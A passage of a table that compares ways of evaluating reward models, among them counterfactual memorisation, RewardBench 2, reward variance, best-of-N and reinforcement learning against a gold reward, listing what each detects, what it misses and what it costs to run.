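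| Counterfactual memorisation | Pairs whose labels the model had to memorise | Whether those labels are wrong, and the effect on a policy | Dozens of training runs |
| RewardBench 2 | Mistakes about checkable answers, and uneven scores for equally good ones | Personal preferences, and how well the reward model suits a policy | About 8 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30 for a 70-billion-parameter one |
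| Reward variance | Scores too similar to teach a policy quickly | Whether the differences in score are right | Several responses per prompt from the policy, but no labels |
| Best-of-N with a gold reward | Mistakes among the highest-scoring responses | Faults that only reinforcement learning reaches | Many responses per prompt, which all the reward models can share |
| Reinforcement learning with a gold reward | Gold reward that stalls or falls | Which fault in the reward model is responsible | A full training run for each reward model and setting |
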